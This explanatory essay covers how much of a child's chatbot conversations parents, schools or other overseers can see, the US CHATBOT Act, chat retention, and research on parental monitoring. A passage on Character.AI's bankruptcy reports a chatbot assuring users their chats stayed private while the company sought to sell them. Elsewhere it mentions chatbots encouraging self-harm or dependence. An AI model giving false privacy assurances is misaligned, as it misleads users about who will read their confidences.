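# How much of an AI conversation a third-party overseer should be able to see

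## Who oversees AI conversations, and the four levels of access

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to do homework, draft emails, look up symptoms and talk through their troubles. These conversations ordinarily involve two parties, the user and the company that provides the chatbot. An overseer is a third party, such as a parent or an employer, who gets some view of what the user and the chatbot wrote. Overseers can have one of four levels of access: the full text, a list of subjects, a table of statistics, or an alert sent only when something looks wrong. Legislators, companies and families disagree about which level an overseer should have.

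Much of the argument concerns children, because many of them use chatbots, often without adults knowing. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 young people, reports that 67% of Americans aged 9 to 17 have used one. Among those who had used AI of any kind, 57% had asked it about their health or body, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey from autumn 2025, reports that 64% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did.

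### One conversation at four levels

Suppose a 15-year-old, Nora, opens a chatbot shortly before midnight and asks for help with a history essay. The chatbot drafts an outline. Twenty minutes later she writes that she can't concentrate and has skipped lunch every day this week, and asks whether this matters if she feels fine. The chatbot replies that regularly skipping meals can harm her and suggests that she talk to a parent or a doctor. She thanks it and goes back to the essay.

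The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or help with distress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

A full log is the complete text of a known user's conversations, including both prompts and replies. An overseer with Nora's full log can read her exact remark about lunch and the chatbot's answer. The log also contains the essay outline and everything else she typed that month, including anything she wrote about her friends or the overseer, so someone still has to search it for the two sentences that matter.

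A topic summary briefly describes or lists the subjects that one known user discussed, without the wording of the conversation. Nora's might read "History" and "Health", though "Health" could equally refer to a question about a sprained ankle. Meta offers parents lists of this kind, in which a teenager's question about how to code a website may appear as "Technology", according to its *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

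Aggregate statistics are counts or patterns across many users that single out no one. Nora's school might learn that 4% of its students' conversations in October touched on food or body image, up from 2% in September. The school might then hire a counsellor or change a health lesson, but nobody would have a reason from these figures to speak to Nora. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) introduced an analysis tool of the same name that shows the company's analysts patterns of this kind, though staff who enforce the company's usage rules can go on from a pattern to review individual accounts.

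An alert is a message sent to an overseer only when a system classifies a conversation as crossing a set threshold. Nora's mother might get a text saying that her daughter had discussed habits linked to disordered eating, or she might get nothing if the system treats a week of missed lunches as too weak a sign. ChatGPT's safety alerts to parents work at this level and leave out the conversation itself, as OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains.

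Parents tend to want more than one of these levels of access. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 24 parents in the United States simulated exchanges between a child and a chatbot, with prompts ranging from "I love you" to a request for help starting a fire unnoticed. Twenty of the parents wanted alerts, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries. Many who asked for transcripts or summaries saw them as a supplement to alerts. One wanted to sit beside the child while they used the chatbot. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, and parents' wishes depended more on the child's age and character than on the subject of the exchange. With so few parents, the counts show the range of wishes but are weak evidence of how common each one is. The researchers also did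 not question any children.

### How the levels differ

Full logs reveal the most text of the four levels, but a level that reveals more isn't always more useful to the overseer. Although a topic summary covers Nora's whole week, her mother learns far more about the missed lunches from an alert about a single moment than from the word "Health" in the summary.

The levels also differ in whether the overseer learns who was talking. Full logs, topic summaries and alerts all identify Nora, but aggregate statistics do not if the groups are large enough. A figure for "students in the advanced Latin class", for example, may describe only three people. Text with the names removed falls between the levels. A researcher can read it word for word without knowing who wrote it, although people often reveal who they are by mentioning a school, a street or an illness.

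The levels also differ in who decides what gets passed on. With a full log, the overseer does the selecting, which takes time and some idea of what to look for, and an overseer may lack either. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) argues that a teenager's venting about a fight with a friend looks like any other conversation, even to a parent who reads the log. At the other levels, a company has already made the selection by drawing up the list of topics, setting the minimum size for a group, or fixing the threshold for an alert, and the overseer sees only the result.

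Users may or may not know that an overseer has access, and those who do may still not know when a particular item has been sent. Nora might have agreed to alerts a year ago and not know that her mother received one last night. Advance notice lets her decide what to write, whereas secret access leaves her talking freely until she finds out, and then she may trust neither her mother nor the chatbot.

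Timing matters most in an emergency. One parent in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), an interview study with parents and experts, wanted a text message "right now" if a child wrote something suicidal. An alert can in principle arrive within minutes. A full log can be just as fast, but only if someone is reading it at the time. Weekly topic lists and monthly statistics come too late for a crisis that unfolds in an evening.

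A family can move between the four levels of access. Driscoll's team propose that children should have privacy by default and that families should agree on "who sees what, when, why, and for how long". Under their plan, the parent and child would talk first after an alert. The parent could then get more access if necessary, with the child's knowledge, and give it up once the worry had passed. Nobody has shown that families would keep to such an agreement.

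### The overseers and what they want to catch

Parents mostly want to know whether their child is in danger, but they also want to know what the child intends. Of the 24 parents Driscoll and colleagues interviewed, 20 worried that a child's prompt might reveal a harmful intention, such as humiliating a classmate. Many reacted more strongly to the prompt than to the chatbot's answer.

Schools have the same concerns about self-harm and violence, and they also worry about cheating. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of teenagers thought students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. A school is responsible for hundreds or thousands of children, so its staff can read only a small fraction of what the children write.

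Employers worry that staff may paste customer records or unreleased plans into an outside chatbot, or use a work account for something unlawful. Managers may also want to know whether anyone uses the software the company pays for, which they can learn from usage counts without reading any conversations.

Auditors and regulators check the provider's conduct. An auditor might read a sample of conversations to see whether the chatbot referred a suicidal user to a crisis line and whether the company's safety systems work as it claims. The user's identity usually doesn't matter. Researchers also study groups rather than individuals, for instance to learn whether heavy users tend to be lonelier, but they answer to a university or a journal and can't order changes.

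Clinicians can also be overseers. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching tool for people in therapy. The treating clinician can open a client's conversations, receives safety alerts, and can switch the tool off. The clinician therefore has two of the four levels of access at once, along with a duty of care and professional training that most parents and managers lack.

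### The provider behind the overseer

The provider is already a party to the conversation, so it is not an overseer in this sense, but it can usually read the text. Google warns users in its Gemini privacy notice to leave out anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", according to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). Trained reviewers at OpenAI evaluate serious self-harm concerns before the company notifies a parent. Anthropic lets its enforcement staff trace a suspicious pattern to the individual accounts behind it. However, some organisations have agreements under which the provider stores none of their conversations, so it cannot summarise them later.

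So when a parent gets alerts instead of transcripts, the child's words stay private from the parent but not from the company. The parent also has to trust the company's filtering. If no alert comes, Nora's mother cannot tell whether her daughter is fine or the system missed something. Only someone who can compare the alerts with the conversations can find out, such as an auditor, or a tester who writes alarming messages from a trial account and checks whether alerts arrive.

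### Measuring what gets through

Recall is the share of real cases of concern that a system flags. If 200 students in a school district are developing an eating disorder and the system flags 160 of them, its recall is 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. If the system flags 650 students in total, including those 160, its precision is about 25%.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. Anthropic reports that its safety classifiers, which label conversations as harmful or harmless, sometimes missed violating content when a user asked for a translation, which lowers recall. The classifiers also lost precision by flagging job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, because a CV is full of personal information.

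The base rate is how common the case of concern is among all users or conversations. If the district has 10,000 students, then 200 cases make a base rate of 2%. Base rates do a lot to determine precision, as a formula makes plain. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of unaffected students whom the system flags by mistake. Then

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

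With r at 80%, f at 5% and b at 2%, precision is about 25%, as above. If the problem were ten times rarer, with 20 cases among the 10,000 students, the same system would flag 16 real cases and 499 mistaken ones, and precision would fall to about 3%. About 30 families would get a false alarm for every one that got a true one. A provider can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system would then also miss some of the 16 real cases. Human reviewers can filter out mistakes too, but this delays alerts and means that a stranger reads the messages.

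Metadata is information about a conversation other than its content, such as its time, length and participants. A parent could learn from metadata that Nora was typing at midnight on a school night without seeing what she wrote, and might reasonably ask her about sleep.

Retention is how long a provider keeps conversations. If the provider deletes them after 30 days, a parent who grows worried in June cannot read conversations from April, whatever level of access the parent has. Longer retention preserves evidence, but it also leaves a 15-year-old's confidences available to later overseers and to anyone who breaks into the provider's systems.

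A chilling effect occurs when people say or ask less because they expect someone to be watching. If Nora knows that her mother reads the log, she may ask about the essay and leave out the lunches. One expert interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* argued that no young person would willingly use a platform that logged all their conversations for parents. That prediction is probably too sweeping, since plenty of children use school accounts that they know adults can inspect. It is more plausible that children would keep using the platform but say less, which would make recall misleading. Recall counts only cases that show up in the conversations, so a system could flag every worrying message on a platform where worried children had stopped writing them.

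The same questions therefore apply to every product, law or rule that gives an outsider a view of these conversations. What does the overseer see, about whom, how soon, and with whose knowledge? Which problems can the overseer catch with that information, and which will they miss? And how does the arrangement harm the person talking, through lost privacy, false alarms, and questions they decide not to ask?

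## The CHATBOT Act: a full record for parents

The CHATBOT Act is a United States Senate bill that would let parents read their children's full conversations with a chatbot. They would do this through linked "family accounts", which would also let them control their children's use of the chatbot. Republicans Ted Cruz and John Curtis and Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff introduced the bill on 28 April 2026 as S. 4407. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved an amended version on 5 August 2026. To become law, the bill would still have to pass the Senate and the House and get the president's signature.

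### What the April text requires

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as introduced, would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager aged 13 to 17 could have an ordinary account, but the company would first have to notify a parent, make reasonable efforts to get that parent's verifiable consent, and offer the parent a family account.

With a family account, a parent could limit the child's time with the chatbot, switch off notifications, purchases, badges and unprompted messages, and decide how long the chatbot may draw on old conversations. Section 5(a)(3) adds access to "a full record of the conversations and activity" and to features for analysing that record "at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale", but the phrase presumably refers to software that searches or summarises months of chats. Parents would also get an alert when a child tried to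 get round a control, but the April text has no alert for a conversation about suicide.

| | Under 13 | 13 to 17, with a family account | 13 to 17, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits, notifications, rewards and purchases | Strictest setting at first; the parent can relax it | Strictest setting at first; the parent can relax it | Strictest setting; neither parent nor teenager can relax it |
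| Full record for the parent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alert when the child tries to get round the controls | Yes | Yes | No |

It is unclear whether parents would have access to the record by default. Section 5(b) makes the most protective option the default for every listed "parental control or setting", and the list includes access to the record. A cautious company would probably turn access on by default.

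The bill doesn't require anyone to tell the child that a parent can read the record or has read it. The company has to explain the controls to the parent before the parent creates the account. It also has to attach a clear description to each default setting, and a teenager might come across these descriptions. The on-screen label that the bill provides for only reminds users that the chatbot is not a person. Nora, the 15-year-old who mentioned her missed lunches, would probably know that her mother had consented to the account, but she would not know how often, if ever, her mother read the log.

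Some parents could also get conversations from before the Act took effect. A year after its passage, companies would have to close the existing accounts of teenagers whose parents had not consented and delete the data, but for 90 days the teenager or the parent could ask for a copy. If Nora's mother refused consent, she could request what Nora had typed in earlier years, when Nora had no reason to expect her mother to read it. The right covers "personal data", so regulators or courts might have to decide how much of a chat that includes.

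Other conversations would never enter the record. The bill applies to services whose primary function is a chatbot, so it may not cover a chatbot inside a social network, and it exempts products that mainly teach. The rules for teenagers apply when someone creates an account, which leaves out chatbots that people can use without logging in. A teenager who wanted privacy could also borrow a friend's phone. A parent with a family account might therefore mistake what her child was willing to type into one account for everything the child had said to chatbots.

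### The August amendments

The Senate Commerce Committee changed the bill before approving it. According to Cruz's remarks in the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the amended bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. The April text did not require companies to alert parents to danger.

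In August, Cruz described family accounts as a way for parents to oversee their child's activity and did not mention a full record, so the wording of section 5(a)(3) may have changed. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to its *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, called the prospects of the committee's bills in the House uncertain because an earlier online safety bill stalled there after passing the Senate overwhelmingly.

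### From a right to ask to a standing feed

American parents already have some access to the information companies hold about their younger children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The federal rule implementing the act also gives parents a right of review (16 CFR 312.6). When a parent asks, the company must describe the kinds of information it has collected from the child and let the parent see the information itself, after checking that the person asking is the parent. The parent can also forbid further collection and have the company delete what it holds.

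Suppose Nora were 11 and used a chatbot that accepted children. Under COPPA, her mother could write to the company, prove who she was and see what it held on Nora. If the company deleted chats after 30 days, she would see only the last 30 days, because COPPA lets her see whatever the company has but doesn't require it to keep anything for her. She would have to ask again to see what Nora wrote the following month. With a family account, she could open the log whenever she liked.

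The difference in effort changes how often parents look. Few parents would file a request without a particular worry, but reading an open log takes seconds and can become a habit. A child who knows this has more reason to leave things out of the conversation. The April text includes two studies, one on chatbots and children's relationships and one on how well the Act's controls work. Neither study has to examine what children stop writing to a chatbot once a parent can read it.

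Under COPPA, parents can review the data collected from their child, stop further collection and have the data deleted, and they can use all three rights to check on the company. They would mainly use the CHATBOT Act's record, which comes with tools for analysing the child's conversations, to check on the child. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Mullin (2026) argues that the bill inverts COPPA's protections because companies would probably end up collecting more data about young users.

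The new right would also last five years longer. An 8-year-old may ask mostly about dinosaurs and fractions, while a 16-year-old may ask about contraception, whether he is gay, or how to live with his parents until he can leave home. The bill would give parents the same access to both children's logs. It has no clause on what happens to the record when the teenager turns 18.

### The case for showing parents everything

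The sponsors want parents to decide how children use chatbots. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*, Cruz complained that chatbots had left many parents "in the dark", and Curtis wanted "parents—not algorithms" to be in control. There are good reasons to think that parents need the full log for this.

A parent knows things about a child that no filter can find in a conversation. If Nora had recovered from an eating disorder at 12, her remark about skipping lunch all week would alarm her mother at once. If the family were fasting for Ramadan, her mother would not worry. A classifier given only Nora's words would have to score the remark the same way in both cases, so it would either alert her mother needlessly during Ramadan or fail to alert her to a possible relapse.

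A parent with the full log also would not depend on the company's threshold for sending alerts, which sometimes fail to arrive. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm asked ChatGPT about suicide, eating disorders and drugs from four linked teenage accounts in October 2026, and two of the four parent accounts received no warning. A parent who opened a full log would have found those questions.

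The log also contains the chatbot's replies. The sponsors worry about chatbots that encourage self-harm or make a child emotionally dependent, and an alert about the child's distress may not reveal that the chatbot made it worse. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, also warns that the dangers can grow in long conversations. A chatbot's tone might change over several weeks without any single message triggering an alert, and a parent who read all the messages together might notice the change.

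These arguments are strongest for a parent who has a specific worry and knows roughly where to look. The log is too long for everyday supervision. Users of Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, typically spend two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). At about 60 hours of conversation a month, a parent who read four times as fast as the conversation took place would still need 15 hours a month to read it all.

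Most parents would therefore use the analysis features, which the company would build, so its software would again influence which remarks they noticed. Parents with the log could at least check the software's summary against the conversation, which parents who get only alerts can't do. But parents usually check only when they already suspect a problem, and a reassuring summary wouldn't make them suspicious.

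The sponsors' case also assumes that the parent is on the child's side. A girl whose father hits her may ask a chatbot what to do, and with a family account he could read the question. The April text has no exception for conversations about a parent, and no way for a child to keep one private. An alert system can at least have a rule against notifying the person the child fears, although a company would often struggle to apply it.

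### The objections, and what supporters can answer

EFF objects that the bill would impose one way of supervising teenagers on every family. Every covered company would have to build the monitoring system, even if most of its users' parents didn't want it, and offer the same system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. EFF points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need parental permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and sees no reason to require it for asking a chatbot the same question.

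Supporters can answer that family accounts are optional for teenagers. A parent can consent to an ordinary account instead, or open a family account and not read the log. EFF replies that every family with a teenager would still have to go through the consent process, where the company must offer the monitoring. That reply is fairly weak, because parents can easily decline an offer on a consent form.

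The rules on settings are a better reason to doubt that the choice is free. Without a family account, the company has to fix a teenager's settings at their strictest, and the bill gives no figure for the time limit. If a company set it at 30 minutes a day, a father who wanted his 17-year-old to have longer for coursework could change the limit only by opening a family account, which would also give him access to everything she wrote. Senators could remove this pressure by letting parents change the settings without getting access to the conversations. Even then, the teenager would have no say in whether her parent got access.

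Parents of younger children can only accept a family account or keep the child off the chatbot. This restriction is easier to justify because an 8-year-old needs closer supervision and COPPA already requires parental consent at that age.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, is more concerned with how companies would find out who is a child. In *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, it points out that a company could be liable if circumstances fairly implied that a user was under age, with penalties above $50,000 per violation. The safest course for the company would be to check everyone's age with identity documents or face scans. Adults would then have to give up their anonymity to use a chatbot, and the company would hold more sensitive data.

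Supporters can point to section 7, under which nothing in the Act requires companies to verify ages or collect new data about them, and to section 4, which doesn't require a teenager or parent to show government identification. Companies would still have an incentive to check ages, though, because one that guessed wrong would risk the penalty. The objection is serious, but it applies to almost any law with special rules for minors. A law that gave parents only alerts would raise the same problem, so the objection doesn't help to decide how much a parent should see.

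In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, proposes one way to reduce the problem. Parents could set a "child flag" once on a device, and apps and websites would have to check for it. Adults would not need to prove anything. Like every other parental control, the flag would depend on parents setting it.

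Ambrose calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its sponsors for letting parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications. Those controls work without anyone reading a conversation, so Congress could keep them and drop the full record. Industry has asked for less regulation than that. *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (Casper, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told the committee that parents should rely on the tools they already have. Its members would have to pay for new ones.

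### Who else reads stored conversations

EFF also warns that stored conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people involved in lawsuits. Companies already keep large numbers of chats, so we can see who has asked for them.

In late 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against the company. The users who wrote those conversations had no part in the dispute. The publishers' side could get access to the logs because OpenAI still had the text. Removing identifying details only partly protects the users, because what they wrote may still identify them.

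Character.AI's bankruptcy could also give a buyer access to users' chats. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" and asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman.

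But when users asked whether their conversations were private, Smalley reports, a chatbot answered that it would not share them without explicit permission. A chatbot posing as a therapist told consumer groups testing the app, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) takes that exchange from a notice that state attorneys general filed with the court. A teenager who believed such an answer had no reason to withhold anything from the chatbot.

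The leading bidder for the chats was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware one day before Character.AI chose it. According to Brinsa, it offered $10 million for a package that included the app, its AI models, the user accounts and the chats, on condition that the court let the chats be transferred without users being asked again. Disney bid separately for a licence to some of the technology, without the user data. The package covers the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The offer for the whole package comes to less than 50 cents an account.

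The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. According to North Carolina's attorney general, by the end of November the court had ordered one to review any sale of user data. By then, 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale. Character.AI had scheduled an auction for 1 December. Users who wrote to the chatbot years ago could not have known who would later seek their messages. The court can restrict or block a sale of the data, which gives users some protection, but only if a judge acts and officials choose to intervene.

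### Retention and parental access

Parents' access to logs played no part in either event. OpenAI and Character Technologies kept the conversations for their own reasons, which was enough for a court to order some of them produced and for a bidder to offer to buy others. The risk of a sale, a court order or a theft from the company's servers comes from the company keeping the conversations, and it would remain even if Congress barred parents from reading them.

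The CHATBOT Act could expose more chats to buyers, thieves and litigants by leading companies to keep them longer. Showing parents the chats adds nothing to what a buyer could get if the company already keeps them indefinitely. But if the company would otherwise delete chats after 30 days, a duty to maintain a full record might leave a teenager who joined at 13 with 60 months of conversations on file by her eighteenth birthday, instead of one. The parent's verified consent would also link the record to a real family.

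EFF describes the record as permanent and claims that the bill addresses none of the resulting risks. Both claims are somewhat overstated. The April text sets no period for keeping the record, and section 7(c) limits the use and retention of data that a company "voluntarily" collects to comply with the Act. It is doubtful that chats the company must show to parents count as voluntarily collected, so the limit may not help much. A clear deletion deadline would be safer.

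The bill's limits on a chatbot's memory restrict how long the chatbot may use earlier messages to write new replies, not how long the log is kept. A parent could set the memory period to a single day while the log stayed on file for years. At the same meeting, the committee debated a 30-day memory limit in another bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act. Casper reports that the limit survived, but LaCasse, in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, reports that an amendment from Cruz to remove it passed by 15 votes to 13. The committee's list of adopted amendments includes one from Cruz, which favours LaCasse's account.

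Parental access also creates risks within the family. Anyone with the parent's password, including a sibling or an abusive former partner, can read the child's log. Parents in a custody dispute may search it for evidence against each other. A parent can also send a copy of a conversation to a relative or a school, and the company cannot delete that copy. Strict rules on bankruptcy sales would not prevent any of this, nor would a short retention period if the parent read the log every evening.

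Congress could reduce the first kind of risk without ending parental access. A company might show parents a rolling record of the past 30 days and delete everything older. Nora's mother could still find the remark about the missed lunches, and a later buyer of the company would get only one month of Nora's conversations. But parents could not look further back. The Federal Trade Commission, which would enforce the Act, would probably have to decide whether a 30-day record counts as "full" under the April text.

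## What parents notice and miss in children's chats

A parent who can open a full log, as the CHATBOT Act would allow, still has to find the parts that matter. Three recent studies bear on how well parents might do this. One compares what parents and teenagers write about chatbots on Reddit. In the other two, researchers showed parents short exchanges between a young person and a chatbot and asked what worried them. None of the researchers watched parents search their own child's log. Older research, mostly about teenagers' lives offline, covers how parents learn what their children are doing.

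### Parents and teenagers on Reddit

Berkane and colleagues studied posts about AI companions. The term covers apps such as Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when someone uses them for company, comfort, roleplay or romance. They gathered about 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026, from six forums for parents and two for teenagers. They removed deleted posts, duplicates and very short posts, then searched the rest for chatbot names and words such as "AI" and "bot", which left 10,780 posts. A language model then picked out the 1,628 about companions, of which 1,489 came from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents'.

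The researchers drew up 20 codes, such as "attachment and dependence", from earlier research and from reading a few hundred posts. A second language model applied the codes to all 1,628 posts, and a post could have several codes or none. To check the model, two researchers coded 100 posts by hand. The last column below gives the model's agreement with them as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

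| What the post mentions | Parents' posts | Teenagers' posts | Agreement with human coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 47% | 6% | 0.85 |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 16% | 19% | 0.84 |
| Use for emotional support or advice | 19% | 31% | 0.76 |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 5% | 27% | 0.57 |

These are percentages of posts about companions, so they don't measure how many teenagers turn to chatbots for support. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12% did in its survey of American teenagers. In the Reddit posts, parents raised sexual content about seven times as often as teenagers did, while teenagers mentioned emotional support as a benefit about five times as often as parents.

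Berkane's team explain the difference by what someone outside the conversation can notice. Some kinds of use leave signs beyond the chat, such as a lit screen at two in the morning. Parents can see these without reading the chat, which would explain why they raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Other kinds, such as sexual messages, stand out to anyone skimming the log, and many of the parents had found these messages by looking through a child's chat history.

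When a child vents to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, neither lost sleep nor alarming words will alert a parent. The child types for ten minutes after school, and the messages look as ordinary as a request for help with an essay. But these conversations can show how much a child relies on a chatbot. One teenager wrote of having no family to confide in, only ChatGPT. Another asked during a chatbot outage how to hold back thoughts of suicide without it.

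Parents may not hear of companion apps until something goes wrong. Teenagers named these apps in 49% of their posts and parents in only 24%, although both groups named general assistants about equally often. PolyBuzz was the only companion app that parents named more often than teenagers did, typically because they had just discovered a child using it.

But the posts can't prove the explanation. Parents often write to a forum because they found something alarming, so sexual messages might dominate their posts even if they had noticed everything else too. A father who notices his son is calmer after talking to a chatbot has little reason to post about it. The parents also wrote about children of any age, including pre-schoolers. Only 139 posts were from parents, so the 5% that mentioned emotional support as a benefit amounts to seven posts.

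Machine coding adds some error, especially for that benefit, where agreement between the model and the human coders was only moderate. But the error would have to be very large to close the gap. Even if the model had missed half of the parents' posts that mentioned the benefit, the true figure would be only 10%.

A more serious problem is that the 5% depends on whether parents thought emotional support helped their children, as well as on whether they noticed it. Parents mentioned emotional support as a use in 19% of their posts, so some of them knew that children confided in chatbots but didn't think it did them good. The much smaller gap between 19% and 31% is a better guide to what parents miss.

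Logs did help some of these parents. One found messages encouraging suicide in her daughter's chat history. Another noticed an ordinary worry when reading that a daughter had asked what to do when she and her friends fight. But a third knew that her daughter was deleting chats.

### Parents judging a single exchange

The 24 parents whom Driscoll and colleagues interviewed had an easier task than a parent reading a chat log. Each scenario they saw was one message and one reply, so they didn't have to search for the message that mattered. The researchers used a language model to invent 160 exchanges between a child and a chatbot, cut them to 66 distinct ones, and asked four other parents to rate them. They chose the final 12 from those the raters found realistic but disagreed about.

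Even so, parents often couldn't tell why a child had sent a message. In one scenario, a child asked for the easiest way to open a door without a key. The child might be locked out of the house or might want to get into a neighbour's shed. Fourteen of the 24 parents wanted the chatbot to find out what the child intended before it answered. A parent who reads such a message in a log a week later has to ask the child what the reason was.

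More of the parents wanted alerts than full transcripts or summaries. Those who wanted transcripts hoped to learn more about their child's state of mind than they could from an alert. One said the full interaction would reveal more about "where my child is coming from". Another was content with a weekly summary of keywords and didn't need to know right away if a child told a chatbot "I love you".

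Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often and tended to prefer alerts about worrying prompts. Some parents expected to monitor less as their child grew up, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fearing that a parent would read it. This pattern is tentative because the sample included only four parents of children aged 6 to 8 and six parents of teenagers aged 16 to 18.

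Wanting to see a child's chats also does not mean that a parent will look at them. Of the 21 parents whose children had used a chatbot, 10 did not monitor that use.

### Single events and patterns over time

For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 gave researchers 253 chats, from which the researchers chose eight excerpts. In the main study, eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology read up to four excerpts each and explained what they found harmless or dangerous.

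Parents tended to judge a conversation by single events, and often rated all of it as high risk after one mention of suicide or one flirtatious message. Experts paid more attention to whether a subject came up again, grew more intense or took up more of the young person's time.

Parents and experts also disagreed about when to involve parents. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as emergencies. Experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis, though they differed on what counts as one. One would report any mention of suicide, as a counsellor would. Another would respond to a passing mention with a helpline number and notify the parents if the mentions became a pattern.

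Judging by single events makes sense for suicide, because a parent who waits for a second mention may be too late. It also produces false alarms, since teenagers joke, quote songs and write dark stories. Looking for patterns works better for problems that build up slowly. Suppose that two weeks after telling the AI about her week of missed lunches, Nora asks how many calories an apple has, and later asks for an excuse to miss a friend's birthday dinner. Her mother might overlook any one of these messages, but would probably worry if she read all three together.

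A full log would let her do so, but she would have to keep going back to it and remember what she had read weeks before. The researchers used excerpts partly because some complete chats took up to 40 minutes to read. A trial interview with all eight excerpts lasted more than four hours.

The experts were also only describing how they would judge a conversation. Nobody tested whether they could identify the troubled teenagers from complete logs, or whether parents could learn to do so. Both groups wanted an alert to explain the context and suggest how to talk to the child, rather than provide a raw transcript.

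### What children tell their parents

Long before chatbots, psychologists argued about how parents learn what their teenagers are doing. Many believed that close monitoring kept teenagers out of trouble. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out in *A Historical Overview of the Field* that most studies measured monitoring by asking how much parents knew about a teenager's activities. A parent might know a great deal because she checks up on her son or because he tells her about his day.

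Stattin and Kerr (2000) separated these possibilities in *Parental Monitoring* by surveying 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They asked how much the teenagers told their parents, how much the parents asked, and how far the parents' rules required teenagers to say where they were going. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. Teenagers who told their parents more also tended to break fewer rules and have less contact with the police, according to *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), a Swedish-language article on the same research.

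A correlational study like this can show that well-informed parents tend to have children who talk to them, but not that talking keeps children out of trouble. Parents who hear about a problem early may be able to help, but a boy who has started shoplifting may also stop telling his parents where he goes. A warm relationship may also make a teenager both more open and better behaved. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change something for some families but not others, as they have done in trials of medical confidentiality.

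Tilton-Weaver and Marshall also criticise the way Stattin and Kerr measured disclosure. Only one of their questions asked whether the teenager was willing to tell, so the answers may include things that parents had pressed a child to reveal. Later studies in the United States, Chile and the Philippines still found that parents knew more when teenagers revealed more, and that parents who tried to monitor did not always learn much, so this part of the finding is fairly secure.

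Researchers disagree more about whether monitoring changes behaviour. Kiesner, Dishion and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Dynamics Linking Aspects of Parent Monitoring with Early Adolescent Antisocial Behavior*, followed 303 teenagers in Italy and Quebec for a year. Parents' questions and rules, teenagers' openness and antisocial behaviour were all related. But once the researchers accounted for where each family started, almost none of these predicted a later change in the others. They suggest that parents and children affect each other in the moment rather than a year later.

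A larger study, *A Longitudinal Examination of the Bidirectional Associations Among Perceived Parenting Behaviors* (2011), surveyed 2,941 students every year from grade 9 to grade 12. Parents' knowledge and teenagers' problem behaviour each predicted the other. In a study by Laird and colleagues that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, mothers' questions were associated with falling delinquency among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised. That result is encouraging for parents who want to ask about late-night chats, though it doesn't cover reading what a child wrote.

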